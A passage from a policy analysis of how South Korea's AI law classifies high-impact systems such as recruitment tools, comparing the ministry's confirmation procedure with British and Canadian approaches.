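Recruitment is a listed area, so the hiring tool meets the first condition. The operator might argue that it does not meet the second, because a recruiter reviews every rejection and so the software alone cannot significantly affect anyone. The wording of the second condition does not clearly rule this argument out, because a system that "may" have a significant effect before its mitigations may no longer have one afterwards.

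The list of duties supports the opposite view because it includes human oversight, so the European Commission's argument about Article 14 of the AI Act applies here too. An operator could reply that the Korean duty would still matter for systems whose human reviewers do too little to change the outcome. It is unclear which argument the ministry would accept, and whether it would accept a technical limit more readily than review by a recruiter.

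If the ministry counted human review, its answer would be reliable only while the reviews continued. It would have to state the relevant facts in its answer and require a new request if those facts changed, as American air regulators do with a plant that wants a looser limit. If it ignored mitigations, its answer would stay valid as long as the tool's purpose stayed the same.

### Little sign yet of how the procedure works

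There appears to be no public count of how many companies have asked the ministry for confirmation or how often it has found a system to be high-impact. Companies have had little reason to hurry. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year from 2026, except in serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. A company unsure whether the law covers its hiring tool can therefore assume it doesn't with very little risk, whereas the ministry might disagree if asked. The company can also call an official help desk, which may settle simple questions without a formal request.

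Critics disputed the boundaries of the high-impact class long before anyone could test the procedure. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a think tank in Washington, criticised definitions broad enough to include ordinary tools and called computing thresholds blunt. It wanted regulators to look at how systems perform instead of making companies report on their procedures, which would presumably give more weight to good mitigations. The digital rights network APC (2025) reported the opposite complaint, that the class was too narrow and gave the people affected too few remedies. When the government released its draft decree, the headline reported by Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, contrasted "effectively unregulated" with "detrimental to competitiveness".

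Both complaints could be partly true, because a vague definition can seem too broad to a company that fears a fine and too narrow to someone the system has harmed. The ministry would help clarify which systems count as high-impact if it published its answers. It could remove trade secrets and still explain, for example, why one recruitment tool was high-impact and another was not.

### Several opinions or one official answer

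A Korean seller of hiring software can ask whether its tool is in the class, which is a fairly narrow question with a yes or no answer. Britain has no such class, so a British seller needs to know whether its customers' use of the tool would be lawful. It may have to work that out from the ICO's guidance on data and the EHRC's guidance on discrimination, and neither body can promise that the other, or a tribunal, will agree with it.

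A Korean company that has been told whether its tool is high-impact still faces other questions. If the tool is high-impact, the company has to work out what counts as a "meaningful explanation" of a rejection. Even if it isn't, the company may still have to satisfy the Personal Information Protection Commission, one of several authorities that DLA Piper lists as writing guidance on AI. So Korea also has more than one regulator, but a company knows which one to ask whether its tool is high-impact.

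Answering companies individually takes staff time. If 2,000 companies asked for confirmation in a year and each request took three working days, the ministry would need about 27 full-time officials for this work alone. Weighing mitigations would take longer, since officials would have to examine recruiters' records as well as a description of the software. Canada's system avoids most of this work by having departments score themselves. Korea also leaves the first assessment to the company, which reduces the number of requests but lets a careless operator reach the wrong answer without anyone noticing.

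The British approach can be more accurate because regulators see what an employer does after it buys the tool, but that is too late to help a company decide whether to build one. The ICO and the EHRC could partly solve this problem by publishing joint guidance for common cases, such as how much human review a hiring tool needs and what records the employer should keep. Employers could then show both regulators that they had followed the guidance, and the regulators could use their limited staff to check whether the reviews were real.
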